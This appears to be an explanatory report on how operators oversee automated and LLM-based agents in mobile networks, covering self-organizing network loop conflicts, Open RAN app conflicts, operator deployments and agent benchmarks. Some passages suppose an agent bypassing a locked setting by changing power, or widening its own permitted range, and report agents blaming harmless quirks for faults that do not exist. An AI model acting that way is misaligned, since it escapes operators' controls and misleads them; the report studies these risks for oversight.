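# Oversight of AI agents that run communications networks

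## What does software decide in a communications network?

A communications network is the equipment and software that carry phone calls, messages and internet traffic. Engineers at the company that runs the network, called the operator, once set most of the equipment by hand. Software now makes nearly all the moment-to-moment choices, and operators are starting to give it larger decisions about how to set up the equipment, whose traffic goes first and what to block. The industry calls the newest software of this kind an agent. NGMN's *Network Automation and Autonomy Phase III* (2026), a paper from an alliance of mobile operators, defines an AI agent as software that takes in information about the network, reasons over it, and makes or recommends decisions to meet set objectives.

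Oversight is what people do to keep such software within bounds. They can approve its actions beforehand, watch them, undo them, or check the records afterwards. The operator does most of this work. Users, the people and organisations whose traffic the network carries, rarely see the software's decisions, though a call can freeze because of one.

### One video call

*Basic Architecture*, a chapter of Peterson and Sunay's textbook on 5G, divides the mobile network into two main parts. The radio access network consists of the base stations and manages the radio spectrum. The mobile core, which typically serves a metropolitan area, checks each subscriber's identity, tracks where their phone is, counts usage for billing and connects the phone to the internet.

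Before any video can flow, the phone has to join the network. It contacts a nearby base station over a temporary radio link, and the base station passes the request to the core, which authenticates the phone using a secret key on its SIM card. The core then gives the phone an internet address, assigns its traffic a class (a number that specifies how the network should handle it) and has the base station open an encrypted channel. In 5G, the core also picks a slice, which is a share of the network that the operator reserves and gives separate performance targets.

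All of that happens in the control plane, the part of the network that decides where traffic goes and on what terms. The data plane, which mobile engineers call the "user plane", carries the traffic itself, including the pictures and sound. Here the base station's scheduler repeatedly decides how many bytes to send to each phone in the next instant. A gateway in the core forwards the packets, counts them and enforces the subscriber's limits. The wired links between the base station and the core have their own control software. Ameur, Mekrache and colleagues (2026) explain in *LLM-Powered Agentic AI for 5G/6G Networks* that a central controller with a view of the whole transport network can compute routes and balance load across them.

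As the bus moves, neighbouring base stations compare signal measurements and decide which of them should take over the call, a step called a handover. The core holds data back during the switch so that no packets are lost, and when this works the caller doesn't notice the change.

### Configuring, prioritising, policing

Configuring means changing equipment settings such as transmission power, antenna angle, routes and the signal level that triggers a handover. Fierce Network's *Telcos pick up the pace to Level 4 autonomous networks* has an example from T-Mobile's technology chief, John Saw. During a winter storm in January 2026 that left more than a million customers in the United States without electricity, the company's network made around 30,000 antenna adjustments to keep as many people connected as possible.

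Prioritising means ranking traffic when it can't all go at once. 3GPP, the body that writes the specifications for mobile networks, publishes a list of traffic classes. Voice calls have a default priority of 20 and live video has 40, with lower numbers going first. Each voice packet is allowed 100 milliseconds to cross the mobile network, and each video packet 150. 3GPP says the class governs the scheduler's weights, the thresholds for admitting new traffic and the management of queues. A draft at the IETF, the internet's main standards body, covers carrying the same ranking into the wired transport network.

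A call through an ordinary app may get neither of those classes. Each phone starts with one general-purpose channel, and Peterson and Sunay describe how the core can open more channels for particular applications, sometimes after inspecting packets to find flows that need special treatment. The network can therefore treat two video calls differently even if they look identical to the people on them.

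Policing means enforcing limits. For example, the caller on the bus may have used up this month's data allowance. One function in the core holds the rule ("slow this customer to 1 megabit per second"), and the gateway enforces it by delaying or dropping traffic above that rate, so the picture on the call breaks up. Policing also includes filtering traffic and blocking it outright, which is in effect a limit of zero.

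In practice, using one of these powers can have the effects of another. Software with permission only to configure might switch off antennas at night to save electricity. That reduces the capacity of the cell (the area one antenna serves), so the scheduler has to delay some users' traffic. The software might also change a handover setting that moves one neighbourhood's users onto a crowded cell. Someone who checked only the traffic rules would miss both changes.

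### The closed loop

Much of this software measures, decides, acts and measures again in a closed loop, without anyone approving each step. In *Intelligence as a Founding Principle*, Chih-Lin I, Hao Xu and colleagues (2026) work through an example from O-RAN, a radio network architecture that lets an operator run control applications from independent suppliers alongside its base stations. Five large operators formed the alliance behind O-RAN in 2018. In the example, an operator wants to save energy at a site with a large antenna array while keeping service quality up.

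1. An application with a trained model works out how far the array can shrink while still meeting the service requirements.
2. It passes those limits, as a policy, to another application that sits closer to the radio.
3. The application near the radio looks at current measurements, picks an array configuration within the limits and requests the change.
4. The base station applies it.
5. Measurements of energy use and service quality flow back and feed the next update of the model.

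A slow loop therefore runs around a faster one, and radio networks add a still faster loop for the scheduler. That loop takes less than a millisecond, according to Peterson and Sunay's *RAN Internals*, another chapter of the textbook. It has to run close to the antenna because information about the radio channel goes stale almost immediately. The next loop out takes between 10 milliseconds and a second, which is enough time to choose a handover target for one user. Loops longer than a second set policy based on trends across many cells. Planning, such as deciding where to add capacity, takes hours or longer.

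Slower loops control more devices. *Understanding O-RAN* (2022) puts the middle loop at more than 100 devices and the slow one at more than 1,000. A bad scheduling decision disrupts one phone's service for a moment, but a bad policy can disrupt service across a district for an evening. The fast loops will carry out that policy thousands of times.

### Rules, trained controllers and LLM agents

Very different kinds of software can carry out the "decide" step. The oldest is the fixed rule, such as "if a cell is more than 80 percent full, move the phones at its edge to a neighbouring cell." An engineer writes the rule, and other engineers can read it. NGMN considers this kind of automation effective for repetitive tasks with clear boundaries. When a problem falls outside the rules, staff have to reassess the situation and rewrite the workflow.

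A trained controller gets its behaviour from data. In reinforcement learning, a common method, the software tries actions, and training strengthens those that earn a higher score. People choose the score rather than writing the behaviour, so omissions from the score matter a lot. If it counts only average speed, training does nothing to protect the phone with the weakest signal. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for 6G AI-RAN* (2026) sorts these controllers by the length of the control loop they run in, from more than a second to under 10 milliseconds.

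An LLM agent uses a large language model, the technology behind chatbots. It can take an intent (a stated outcome, such as NGMN's example "maintain 15 ms latency"), break it into steps and call other software to carry them out. Ameur and colleagues divide automated fault handling into detecting a problem, finding its cause and fixing it. They attribute the interest in LLM agents to the last stage, which requires planning over several steps.

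It is unclear whether these agents are fast enough. *SoK* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 139 groups of papers on software, often using language models, that interprets requests to a network by their meaning. Fifty of the groups claimed that their software fits a control loop or a time limit, but only four backed the claim with measurements that matched it. In the review's own tests, one decision met a 10-second limit on every isolated request but on none when about five requests arrived each second, because the requests queued. This evidence suggests that LLM agents belong in the slow loops. NGMN similarly plans for agents to reason outside real time and call the existing, more predictable controllers as tools.

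Li and colleagues also distinguish between software that selects an action from a supplied list and software that generates its own. A selecting agent can only take actions on the list, but it may still pick one when none is good. In one test, an engine asked for a new option in 45 of 48 cases where the list had no good option. In another, it escalated only 4 of 120 impossible routes. A generating agent can write a configuration that nobody foresaw, so something outside the agent has to check the result.

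### What the operator's staff still do

TM Forum, an industry association of operators and their suppliers, grades automation on a scale from 0 to 5. Its *Level 4 industry blueprint* (2024) divides the running of a network into awareness (noticing what is happening), analysis, decision, execution and intent (setting the goal). For each level, it marks whether people, systems or both do each of these tasks.

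| Level | TM Forum's name | What people still do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | Manual | All five tasks, with software helping only to monitor |
| 1 | Assisted | Analyse, decide and set goals; share awareness and execution with software that runs repetitive subtasks |
| 2 | Partial | Make every decision and set goals; share awareness and analysis |
| 3 | Conditional | Set goals; share analysis and decisions |
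| 4 | High | Share in setting goals |
| 5 | Full | None of the five tasks, in any scenario |

The level definitions have changed slightly. In the original version, TM Forum's *Autonomous Networks* (2019), people alone handled awareness at level 1 and analysis at level 2. The 2024 table lets systems share both tasks, so the same level can now mean somewhat more automation.

A level also describes one job in one part of the network, such as handling faults in the radio network. Telecoms Tech News' *Level 4 autonomous networks explained* (2026) notes that an operator with a couple of level 4 jobs may still be at level 2 or 3 overall, where most operators are. NGMN adds that operators may still want a way to state what a level 5 network should do and to steer it accordingly.

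In the 2019 table, P stands for "Personnel". The scale measures how an operator divides work between its staff and its systems, so the level does not depend on how well an agent treats users.

### Approving and supervising

NGMN distinguishes two roles for people. A human in the loop approves decisions that agents propose, and a change waits until that approval is given. A human on the loop watches and intervenes in exceptional circumstances, so a change goes ahead unless the person stops it.

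Roughly, people still approve actions at level 3 and handle only exceptions at level 4, although NGMN's own sketch of level 4 fault repair keeps a person in or on the loop for high-risk steps. The choice isn't entirely free, because much of what a network does happens too fast or too often for people to approve. If an engineer had spent one minute on each of T-Mobile's 30,000 antenna adjustments, approving them would have taken 500 hours. A scheduler that works in one-millisecond intervals goes through more than 86 million intervals a day in a single cell.

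In such cases, a person can approve only the policy, which consists of the weights, the limits and the list of permitted actions. The person then monitors the results, mostly through key performance indicators (KPIs) such as the share of calls that drop. A KPI averaged over a whole cell can look healthy even when one group of users gets poor service.

### Who has a stake, and why someone has to wait

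The operator sets the goals and pays for the spectrum and electricity, but the equipment vendor often wrote the algorithm. For self-organizing networks, an older kind of automated mobile network, Chih-Lin I and colleagues describe an arrangement in which the operator sets performance targets and the algorithm for meeting them typically runs inside the vendor's software. Peterson and Sunay note that vendors regard their scheduling algorithms as valuable intellectual property. Even the operator may therefore be unable to inspect the algorithm it oversees. Users want their own traffic to arrive, and emergency services need theirs to arrive even in the worst conditions. The regulator has to judge whether the operator kept the rules, often from records that the operator holds.

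These interests conflict when the network is full, because any way of sharing the capacity leaves some people worse off than another would. Suppose a cell can deliver 100 megabits per second and 50 people start video calls that need 4 megabits per second each, or 200 in total. The software can give everyone half of what they need, or it can serve 25 calls properly and leave the other 25 with nothing. An equal split could mean equal speeds or equal airtime, and these differ because a phone far from the mast needs more airtime to receive the same amount of data.

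Technical requirements don't settle whose traffic should get priority. 3GPP's *Priority, QoS, and policy control* observes that emergency and public-safety voice calls share the delay and loss characteristics of ordinary calls, yet can need a different priority. An ambulance dispatcher's call is treated as more urgent because somebody decided it should be, and few people would object. Many more would object if an operator ranked its own video service above a rival's, though the network would use the same class numbers and scheduling weights to do it. An operator that reviews its agent's work should notice if the agent puts ambulance calls last, but it has no reason to stop the agent from putting a rival's video last if it told the agent to do so.

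## What did self-organizing networks show?

Mobile operators began letting closed loops adjust their radio settings in the early 2010s. Engineers call a network that runs this way a self-organizing network, or SON. Its loops are much simpler than an LLM agent, but they have been in commercial use for years. They showed that two loops can each do their own job properly and still undo each other's work, a problem that any later kind of agent also faces.

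The idea of self-organizing networks (SON) came from network operators. Their alliance, NGMN, published an *Informative List of SON Use Cases* (2007) in April of that year. *Use Cases related to Self Organising Network, Overall Description* (2007) followed in May and explained that networks had too many parameters for staff to tune well, and that operators expected to run 2G, 3G and 4G side by side without paying more. 3GPP then included SON in Release 8, its first specifications for 4G. Its *Self-Organizing Networks (SON); Concepts and requirements* (2008) adds that 4G would probably need more base stations than 3G to cover the same area.

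In that document, 3GPP also expected operators to hand over control as they came to trust the software. They would start with open loops, in which staff approve each change the software proposes, and then close the loops, all at once or gradually. Staff would then check from time to time that the network still met its targets, and they could go back to manual control if the software produced unexpected results. 3GPP decided not to standardise the algorithms, so each vendor kept its own.

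### Three functions

Self-configuration prepares a new base station for service. The station authenticates itself, downloads its software and settings, and runs a self-test. One of its settings is a cell identity, which phones use to tell neighbouring cells apart. Only 504 identities exist, so cells have to reuse them. ETSI's *Self-configuring and self-optimizing network (SON) use cases and solutions* (2010), the European edition of a 3GPP report, gives two conditions: an identity must be unique in the area the cell covers, and no cell may have two neighbours with the same identity. Software can check whether an assignment of identities meets both conditions.

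A self-healing network finds faults and works around them. The NGMN Alliance's *Recommendation on SON and O&M Requirements* (2008) suggests that if a cell fails, its neighbours raise their power or tilt their antennas to cover the gap.

Self-optimisation uses measurements to tune a working network, and there is usually no single right setting. In 2007, NGMN described every optimisation as a trade-off between coverage, capacity and performance, so someone has to choose the balance.

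### Two loops and one offset

A phone on the border between two cells, A and B, regularly measures both signals. Simplifying a little, it asks to move from A to B when

signal from B + offset > signal from A + hysteresis

and this stays true for a set time, called the time to trigger. The hysteresis is a margin that stops phones from switching on every flicker of the signal. The offset, in full the "cell individual offset", makes one particular neighbour look stronger or weaker than it is.

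Mobility robustness optimisation adjusts these settings to avoid dropped calls. It classifies each failure by where the phone reconnects. If the link to cell A fails and the phone reconnects in cell B, the handover came too late. If the phone moves to B, loses the link shortly afterwards and reconnects in A, the handover came too early. If it reconnects in a third cell instead, A handed it to the wrong cell. The cells have to exchange reports to tell these cases apart. When a phone returns to A after a premature handover, the failure could look like a late handover from B. In ETSI's report, B therefore checks whether it received that phone from A only moments earlier.

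Mobility load balancing moves phones from crowded cells to emptier ones. Neighbouring cells exchange load measurements, an algorithm compares them, and the cells change their handover settings so that some phones at the border move. In a simple version from *Self Organizing strategies for enhanced ICIC (eICIC)* (2014), a small cell's offset changes at a rate equal to the load of the large cell around it minus the small cell's load, so it stops changing when the loads are equal. The rule contains no term for how well phones receive the small cell's signal.

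According to NGMN's 2008 recommendation, load balancing sets the cell individual offset for phones in active use. ETSI lists the same offset among the settings that robustness optimisation may change. Suppose the hysteresis is 2 decibels (dB), the offset starts at zero, and cell A is full while cell B is nearly empty.

1. With these settings, a phone moves only when B is more than 2 dB stronger than A.
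2. The load-balancing loop raises the offset to 6 dB. Phones now move even when B is almost 4 dB weaker, and the load evens out.
3. Some of those phones can barely hear B. They lose their connections and reappear in A.
4. The robustness loop counts these as early handovers and cuts the offset to 1 dB.
5. Phones near the border stay in A, which fills up again, and the load-balancing loop raises the offset.

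Both loops are working as designed. The people at the border get dropped calls in one phase and a congested cell in the next.

The problem can also occur faster, with a single phone bouncing between cells. After step 2, B's rule would send many of the new arrivals straight back, because A's signal is more than 2 dB stronger. To prevent this, B has to shift its offset towards A in the opposite direction. NGMN therefore asked for cells to share their changes, and 3GPP defined a procedure for negotiating them. This stops the bouncing, but the two loops can still move the agreed setting back and forth.

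ETSI's report requires that load balancing not make any user's service worse than it would be under normal mobility. But the expected results it lists are that some phones at cell borders move to other cells, the load evens out, capacity rises and staff intervene less. None of these results would show whether the phones that moved got worse service.

### What operators reported

AT&T was the prominent early case. In February 2012 its supplier, Intucell, announced that AT&T had begun deploying the software across its wireless network in the United States. According to the announcement, quoted in the trade blog Broadband Traffic Management (2012), trials in California and Georgia had shown "as much as a 10 percent improvement in call retainability" and a 10 percent improvement in throughput. Retainability is the share of calls that don't drop. Since most calls don't drop anyway, the figure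 presumably means about 10 percent fewer dropped calls. After the nationwide rollout, Kris Rinne of AT&T Labs repeated both figures to EE World without the qualifier "as much as".

T-Mobile US used software from Eden Rock Communications. RCR Wireless' *Reverb claims tier one carrier contract in heated SON market* (2014) quotes the claim that testing brought "fewer dropped calls, increased throughput and reduced leakage", but the claim includes no numbers. The same article cites a survey by the research firm Infonetics in which 87 percent of operators had deployed SON, up from 27 percent at the end of 2012. The operators surveyed served a quarter of the world's mobile subscribers, according to IEEE ComSoc Technology Blog's *Infonetics* (2013). An operator with only one function switched on could presumably count as having deployed SON, so the survey is poor evidence of how much control the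 loops had.

Cisco, however, describes several cases in which field staff had switched off a vendor's tool for maintaining lists of neighbouring cells because it could create more problems than it solved. Cisco was selling a rival product, so it had a reason to report these cases. Still, its account fits 3GPP's expectation that staff would take back control from software they didn't trust.

The AT&T figures came from AT&T and its supplier, and each is a single percentage for a whole trial. They don't separate people at the edge of a cell from people at its centre, or customers on cheap plans from customers on expensive ones. A single percentage can hide harm to people at the edge, who are the ones load balancing moves to other cells. For example, a network might carry 9,000 calls near the masts and 1,000 at the borders between cells. If dropped calls fall from 200 to 150 in the first group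 and rise from 50 to 75 in the second, the total falls by 10 percent even though dropped calls at the borders rise by 50 percent. The published figures contain no evidence that this happened to AT&T's customers, but they aren't detailed enough to rule it out.

Operators had asked for finer measurements. NGMN's 2008 recommendation includes throughput, delay and drop rates for each traffic class, and the percentage of phones whose average throughput is unsatisfactory. It also proposes separating results by customer tier, such as gold, silver and bronze. Those categories would help an operator check that its best customers get what they pay for, but they wouldn't show that service had worsened in one neighbourhood.

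### Priorities, locks and coordinators

Research was slow to address conflicts between control loops. Most studies still examined a single function and ignored its interactions with others, according to *Joint Optimization of Coverage, Capacity and Load Balancing in Self-Organizing Networks* (2016).

The standards did address it. 3GPP's *Self-Organizing Networks (SON) Policy Network Resource Model (NRM) Integration Reference Point (IRP)* (2018) defines SON functions as "in conflict" when they try to change the same or associated settings and, as a result, one or more may miss the operator's targets. It lists several policies an operator can set. Applied to cells A and B, they work roughly like this:

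- **Priority.** The robustness loop always wins. Fewer calls drop at the border, but A stays crowded.
- **Weights.** The operator states how much each target counts, and the offset settles somewhere in between.
- **Time lock.** After one loop changes the offset, no loop may change it again for, say, half an hour. The oscillation slows down, but a bad setting also lasts half an hour.
- **Preferred range.** The load-balancing loop may move the offset by only 3 dB either way.
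- **Report.** The software passes the conflict up to the operator's management system.

The European Union funded two research projects on ways to coordinate the loops. SOCRATES, which began in 2008, proposed a coordinator that would align the loops' policies in advance, settle clashing requests and watch for undesirable behaviour such as oscillation. Its successor, SEMAFOUR, tried to derive the settings of all the loops from one set of operator goals, so that fewer clashes would arise.

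These remedies can make a network stable without making it fair. Giving the robustness loop priority over load balancing means accepting slow service for many people in A to prevent dropped calls for a few at its edge. That may well be right, but it is also a decision about users, and under 3GPP's definition a conflict exists only when a loop may miss a target that the operator set.

### Conflicts among Open RAN applications

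O-RAN makes coordination harder because the control applications (xApps) can come from suppliers who never tested them together. *Confidence-Aware xApp Conflict Triage in Open RAN* (Wadud, Golpayegani and Afraz, 2026) distinguishes three types of conflict. In a direct conflict, two applications make incompatible requests for the same setting. In an indirect conflict, one application changes a setting that has a known effect on another application's KPI. An implicit conflict involves an effect missing from the catalogue of known effects.

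*AI-Powered Conflict Management in Open RAN* (2026) describes a typical conflict manager. One component compares every KPI with its target. When a KPI misses its target, a second component looks up the setting that an application changed most recently and identifies the type of conflict. A third decides what to do. This manager looks for conflicts only after a KPI misses its target, so it would not detect harm to a group of users that no KPI covers.

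An earlier system, PACIFISTA (2024), tried to prevent conflicts before deployment. It profiled applications in a sandbox, estimated how severely they would conflict and blocked combinations above a threshold, according to *Twin-Fidelity-Aware Resolution of Direct xApp Conflicts in Open RAN* (2026). It didn't arbitrate between individual requests once the applications were running.

Sinha, Dzaferagic and colleagues (2026), in *Experimental Classification of xApp Conflicts in O-RAN*, ran applications on real equipment, with one base station, five ordinary smartphones and three slices. One application divided the radio capacity among the slices, starting from 34, 33 and 33 percent. About every four seconds, it took capacity from slices that used less than half their share and gave five percentage points to any that were full, if enough capacity was spare. A second application guaranteed one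 phone in each slice 40 percent of the whole cell's capacity.

Those guarantees were impossible to meet. Each was for 40 percent of the cell, but no slice could grow beyond 39 percent, and the three guarantees added up to 120 percent. The researchers created this conflict deliberately to test whether a detector would find it. Over 17 minutes and 276 control cycles, the detector logged 147 cases in which a guarantee exceeded its slice and 49 in which the guarantees together exceeded the cell. It ignored repeats within 20 seconds, so these counts mostly reflect its timer and are weak evidence of how often such conflicts would arise in a commercial network.

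The detector also logged 11 episodes in which a slice's share changed at least four times in a short period, even though only one application was setting those shares. A setting can therefore oscillate without two applications changing it, although the impossible guarantees may have disturbed the traffic the first application was responding to.

Sinha and colleagues met two difficulties that are more troubling for oversight. During the first 150 cycles, slices exceeded their configured maximum in 39 percent of readings. The base station was treating the "maximum" as a weight, so anyone who relied on it as a hard limit would have been wrong. The base station's counters also didn't record which slice a phone belonged to, and a phone's radio identifier changed whenever it reconnected. Even with five phones in a laboratory, the team had to do extra work to find out how much traffic each slice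 was getting, by counting it in the core.

After detecting a conflict, software must still decide whether to intervene. Wadud and colleagues simulated a coverage application requesting more transmission power while an energy-saving application requested less. Their software predicts the weakest signal in the cell, with a margin of error based on its past mistakes (3.36 dB in their example). If even the low end of the predicted range is above the operator's minimum, the software allows both requests. If even the high end is below the minimum, it limits the power cut. Otherwise, it delays the cut and waits for new measurements, up to a time limit. With 13 base stations and 117 devices, this reduced unnecessary interventions by 30 percent.

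Judging success by the weakest signal is useful because it protects the person worst placed in the cell, whom an average would hide. By contrast, Sultana, Adamczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Experimental evaluation of xApp Conflict Mitigation Framework in O-RAN*, measured success by stability. Their conflict resolution cut the variability of download speed by 78 percent in an over-the-air test, but a user's speed can be steady and still low.

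### What carries over to LLM agents

The conflict between control loops applies almost unchanged to LLM agents, because it arises when loops with separate goals share equipment. An agent told to save energy and another told to improve coverage would have the same reason to reverse each other's changes. NGMN still reported limited coordination between local closed loops in 2026, and warned that every part of a network can meet its own KPIs while the service as a whole falls short. Relying on averages also remains a problem, because a more capable agent with the same targets may simply get better at meeting them in ways that hurt people the targets leave out.

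The remedies transfer less well to LLM agents because they depend on how little a SON loop can do. ETSI's report envisages a range of −10 to +10 dB in steps of 0.2 dB for a related offset that guides idle phones, and an engineer could examine all 101 possible values. A time lock works on such a loop because people know in advance which setting the loop changes. An LLM agent with broader permissions could find the offset locked and move the same phones by lowering cell A's transmission power. It might do so without trying to evade the lock, since lowering power is an ordinary way to shrink a crowded cell. 3GPP's definition of conflict includes associated settings such as power and antenna tilt, but someone has to work out which settings are associated and lock them all.

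A record of approved changes in an open loop is also weaker evidence that an LLM agent is reliable. After staff have approved a few thousand changes to one offset, they have seen most of what that loop can do, but the same number of approvals wouldn't show them most of what an agent that writes its own configurations can do. The error margin used by Wadud and colleagues has a similar limit because its guarantee assumes that future prediction errors will resemble past ones, which is doubtful if an agent starts making new kinds of changes.

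Operators can keep some of the old protection by leaving the existing loops in place as tools for agents to call, as NGMN plans. The 5G requirements reproduced in iTecSpec's *Specification level requirements* still allow the robustness loop's targets and offset ranges to be set from outside. An agent that can only request fewer dropped calls from this loop must stay within the loop's range. If the agent also has permission to set the range, it can escape that limit by widening it from 3 dB to 10 dB.

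## What are AI agents allowed to do in networks now?

NGMN reported in August 2026 that most operators run their networks at level 2 or 3 of TM Forum's scale. They hope to reach level 4 over the next few years, starting with the jobs that promise the best financial return. A survey by the IBM Institute for Business Value and TM Forum found a lower level, averaging 1.9 across the parts of the network. Only 6 percent of operators in the survey reported level 4, and 22 percent of executives expected to reach it within three years.

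An autonomy level doesn't show which settings an agent may change. Pearce (2026), in *Autonomous networks are one thing*, describes agents that analyse network data, identify faults and recommend actions, with independent action as a longer-term ambition. Some operators already let software act on live networks without waiting for a person, though that software isn't always an LLM agent.

### What operators report

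Deutsche Telekom has an LLM agent that changes settings on a live network. RAN Guardian, which the company built with Google's Gemini models, has prepared the German radio network for crowds since November 2025, according to the company press release *Deutsche Telekom and Google Cloud Collaborate for Superior Network Experience* (Geelen, 2026). In the launch announcement, Geelen described three components. The first searches public directories and social media for coming events and estimates their size. The second checks whether nearby antennas can carry the expected traffic, then monitors them during the event. The third makes fixes, such as reallocating capacity or adjusting configurations, and records the results.

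The company says RAN Guardian took more than 100 corrective actions at Christmas markets in its first month. During Carnival in February 2026, it checked 611 mobile sites serving about 130 large events. Only five reached peak load, and the agent adjusted those. It is therefore allowed to make changes, but it seems to change only a small part of the network at a time.

Deutsche Telekom also reports that the time needed to manage a major event fell from hours to about a minute. Its launch announcement had given a smaller improvement, from roughly an hour to a few minutes. Neither announcement explains how the company measured this or gives any figure for the service that people at the events received. *Deutsche Telekom expands agentic AI from RAN to network-wide automation* (Tomás, October 2026) reported that the company was keeping human approval for critical changes, but neither announcement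 lists the changes that need it.

That expansion includes MINDR, a group of agents covering the wired transport network and the core as well as the radio network. In early 2026 the company planned MINDR's first production releases for later that year. According to a Deutsche Telekom fact sheet (2026), several of the agents check a suspected cause together to reduce false alarms. This may help less than it appears to if the agents rely on the same model and so tend to make the same mistakes.

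Elisa, a Finnish operator, has automated for much longer. Abir Hossain of Elisa told an industry panel, covered by TelcoTitans, that the company's software carries out configuration changes, updates and rollouts that once needed dedicated teams. Before any change reaches the live network, a digital model estimates its effect on customers. For these routine changes, the model appears to have replaced an engineer's approval.

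Hossain said incidents had fallen by 83 percent over fifteen years while data traffic grew more than twentyfold. The headline of Tomás (2026) is *Elisa says AI automation has cut network incidents by over 80%*, but most of those fifteen years came before LLM agents existed, so the figure is mainly evidence for older kinds of automation. Elisa is now working with Google Cloud on agents that would diagnose problems and act on them. TelecomTV's *Elisa and Google Cloud expand collaboration to deliver AI-driven autonomous networks* describes what the companies want these agents to do but contains no results.

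Vodafone puts its German network at "around Level 3.5". Software there has upgraded more than 12,000 pieces of internet backbone equipment, with deployment automated from end to end. Didier Clavero, who directs network operations for the group, said that automated fault management had halved customers' trouble tickets in Germany, and that a customer satisfaction score for the fixed network had risen by 20 points over three years. The higher score makes it less likely that tickets fell because customers had given up on reporting faults. TelcoTitans' account doesn't distinguish the work of LLM agents from that of ordinary scripts, or specify which changes still need approval.

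Telefónica Germany is at an earlier stage. It has completed a trial with Blue Planet, a software business owned by Ciena, in which agents designed 5G slices, according to Telecompaper's *Telefonica Deutschland joins Blue Planet for concept trial of agentic 5G slicing*. Designing slices comes closer than adjusting antennas to deciding which users get which network resources.

The operators reported all these results themselves. Some of them also think the industry pays too much attention to TM Forum's levels. Clavero said Vodafone judges each automation project by its benefits and doesn't work through the levels one by one. That is sensible for the company, but it means outsiders can learn little about an agent's permissions from either the level or the business results.

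### A repair that crosses domains

One of the three level 4 scenarios in NGMN's report is fault repair. It shows how agents might divide work that now passes between several teams of engineers. NGMN doesn't specify the fault, so suppose that a business customer complains about dropped calls at its office.

1. The customer's ticket goes to a cross-domain agent, which interprets the complaint and decides what to investigate.
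2. This agent delegates the radio part to a fault agent for the RAN, which passes tasks on to more specialised agents.
3. The specialised agents query each other, call diagnostic tools and can try out ideas on a digital twin, a simulated copy of the network.
4. The RAN agent suspects a handover setting but reports limited confidence.
5. The cross-domain agent therefore consults an agent for the core network, which blames an overloaded gateway and wants a different repair.
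6. The cross-domain agent compares the evidence and settles the disagreement using the operator's policies.
7. The agents for each domain carry out the repair. Low-risk steps run automatically, and a person approves or supervises the high-risk ones.
8. The cross-domain agent checks that service has recovered. If the equipment needs physical work, a field engineer goes out with an AI assistant.

The agents disagree here only because the RAN agent was unsure. If it had been confident and wrong, the cross-domain agent might never have consulted the core. The scheme therefore depends on agents recognizing when they might be wrong, as well as on a good procedure for settling disputes.

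Oversight also depends on what counts as "high-risk". NGMN asks for extra checks on actions that may affect service continuity, network stability or security. A change that slightly slowed service in one neighbourhood might not meet any of these criteria, so an agent could make it without consulting anyone.

NGMN finds that existing frameworks give too little guidance on how engineers should receive a problem from an agent, check the agent's decision or override it. In Fierce Network's *NGMN*, an interview about the report, project leaders Johann Reindl and Guenter Klas say that a live service may suffer if the agent looking after it uses up its language model allowance, whereas an engineer who uses up a monthly allowance can simply stop using the model.

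The same workflow can begin without a ticket when the RAN agent detects a fault. NGMN wants most repairs to work this way eventually, and calls the goal "ticket-less" operation. Customers would benefit if repairs began before they noticed a problem. But a complaint can reveal a problem that doesn't show up in the operator's measurements, so an operator that ignored tickets would lose a useful check on its agents.

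### How well agents do the work

Researchers test agents on emulated networks, which run real networking software without carrying users' traffic. *NetConfArena* (Liu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) is the most demanding recent test of how well agents configure networks. An agent receives an instruction in ordinary language, such as a request to send traffic for certain addresses along a particular path. It has 20 turns, in which it can read the devices' settings, enter commands, run diagnostics, wait or declare the task finished. Hidden tests then check how the network behaves, so any configuration that produces the right behaviour can pass.

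The best agent, which used DeepSeek-V4-Pro, fully passed 85 percent of 480 tasks. It declared a task finished in about 76 percent of runs, and was right in roughly 96 percent of those. This is fairly encouraging for oversight, because the agent seldom reported success when it had failed. Many of its other runs reached the turn limit, and about half of these had already got the network into the correct state. The smallest model, Qwen3-8B, passed fewer than 10 percent of tasks. Liu and colleagues tested only Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V4 models, so the strongest models of late 2026 might well score higher.

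Scores from earlier in the year were much lower. GPT-5 completed 24 percent of configuration runs in *NetAgentBench* (2026), published in April, though the two sets of tasks differ too much for a direct comparison.

A change can pass NetConfArena's hidden tests and still do harm. The tests check what the instruction asked for, and they look for unwanted effects only where the instruction explicitly forbids them. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that an agent could pass while cutting off part of the network outside the task. On a live network, this would disconnect users whom the instruction didn't mention.

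Diagnosis is a separate skill, which *FaulT-Bench* (Tseng, Bogahawatta and colleagues, 2026) tested by giving agents 200 trouble tickets for eight emulated networks. Of these tickets, 80 described a real fault accurately, 48 named the wrong device or cause, and 72 were for healthy networks. Another language model graded each answer from 0 to 1, with 70 percent of the score for the diagnosis and 30 percent for the explanation.

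The three agents averaged 0.93 on accurate tickets, and the best, Claude Code, scored 0.94. Tickets that named the wrong device or cause barely affected their scores, because a real fault leaves evidence that an agent can find. The agents did worse when the network had no fault. They often disproved the reported symptom, then kept searching until they found a harmless oddity to blame.

The wording of the ticket mattered a great deal. The researchers rewrote the false reports in several styles, including that of a non-technical customer who is unsure of the cause and gives no device names or addresses. The table shows how often each agent reported a fault in a healthy network, as a share of the runs in which it gave an answer.

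| Agent | Technical ticket with names and addresses | Vague ticket without them |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SADE, with playbooks for common faults | 24% | 34% |
| ReAct, a simple loop of reasoning and acting | 16% | 45% |
| Claude Code, with no additions | 11% | 74% |

Claude Code went from the fewest false alarms to the most, and it failed to answer about half of the vague tickets. SADE and Claude Code used the model Claude Sonnet 4.6, and ReAct used GPT-5. Newer models may do better, but the pattern matters for NGMN's scenario because it begins with a customer's ticket, and most customers can't name the router that serves them. False alarms changed nothing in the test, but in a network that repairs itself, one could lead an agent to try to repair working equipment.

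Repairing a broken configuration in a large network is harder still. Asadli, Hoffman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Agentic Configuration Repair for Computer Networks*, used 231 damaged configurations, for networks of up to 754 devices and 200,000 lines of settings. They scored each attempt by counting requirements, such as "router A must be able to reach this address":

fix score = repaired ÷ (repaired + still broken + newly broken)

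GPT-5 mini achieved the best score, 49 percent. The researchers didn't test the leading laboratories' largest models, so this isn't the limit of what agents can do. Their more lasting finding is that an operator may have to accept fewer repairs in return for fewer new faults. In one comparison, they let GPT-5 mini check its work with a program that predicts how the network will behave. The newly broken share fell from 4.4 to 1.3 percent, but the fix score also fell, from 45 to 41 percent.

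### How much autonomy should agents have?

*Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues, 2026) reviews research up to August 2026. It concludes that studies across the field give fairly good support to agents that look things up and diagnose faults, but much less to agents that change configurations or run closed loops.

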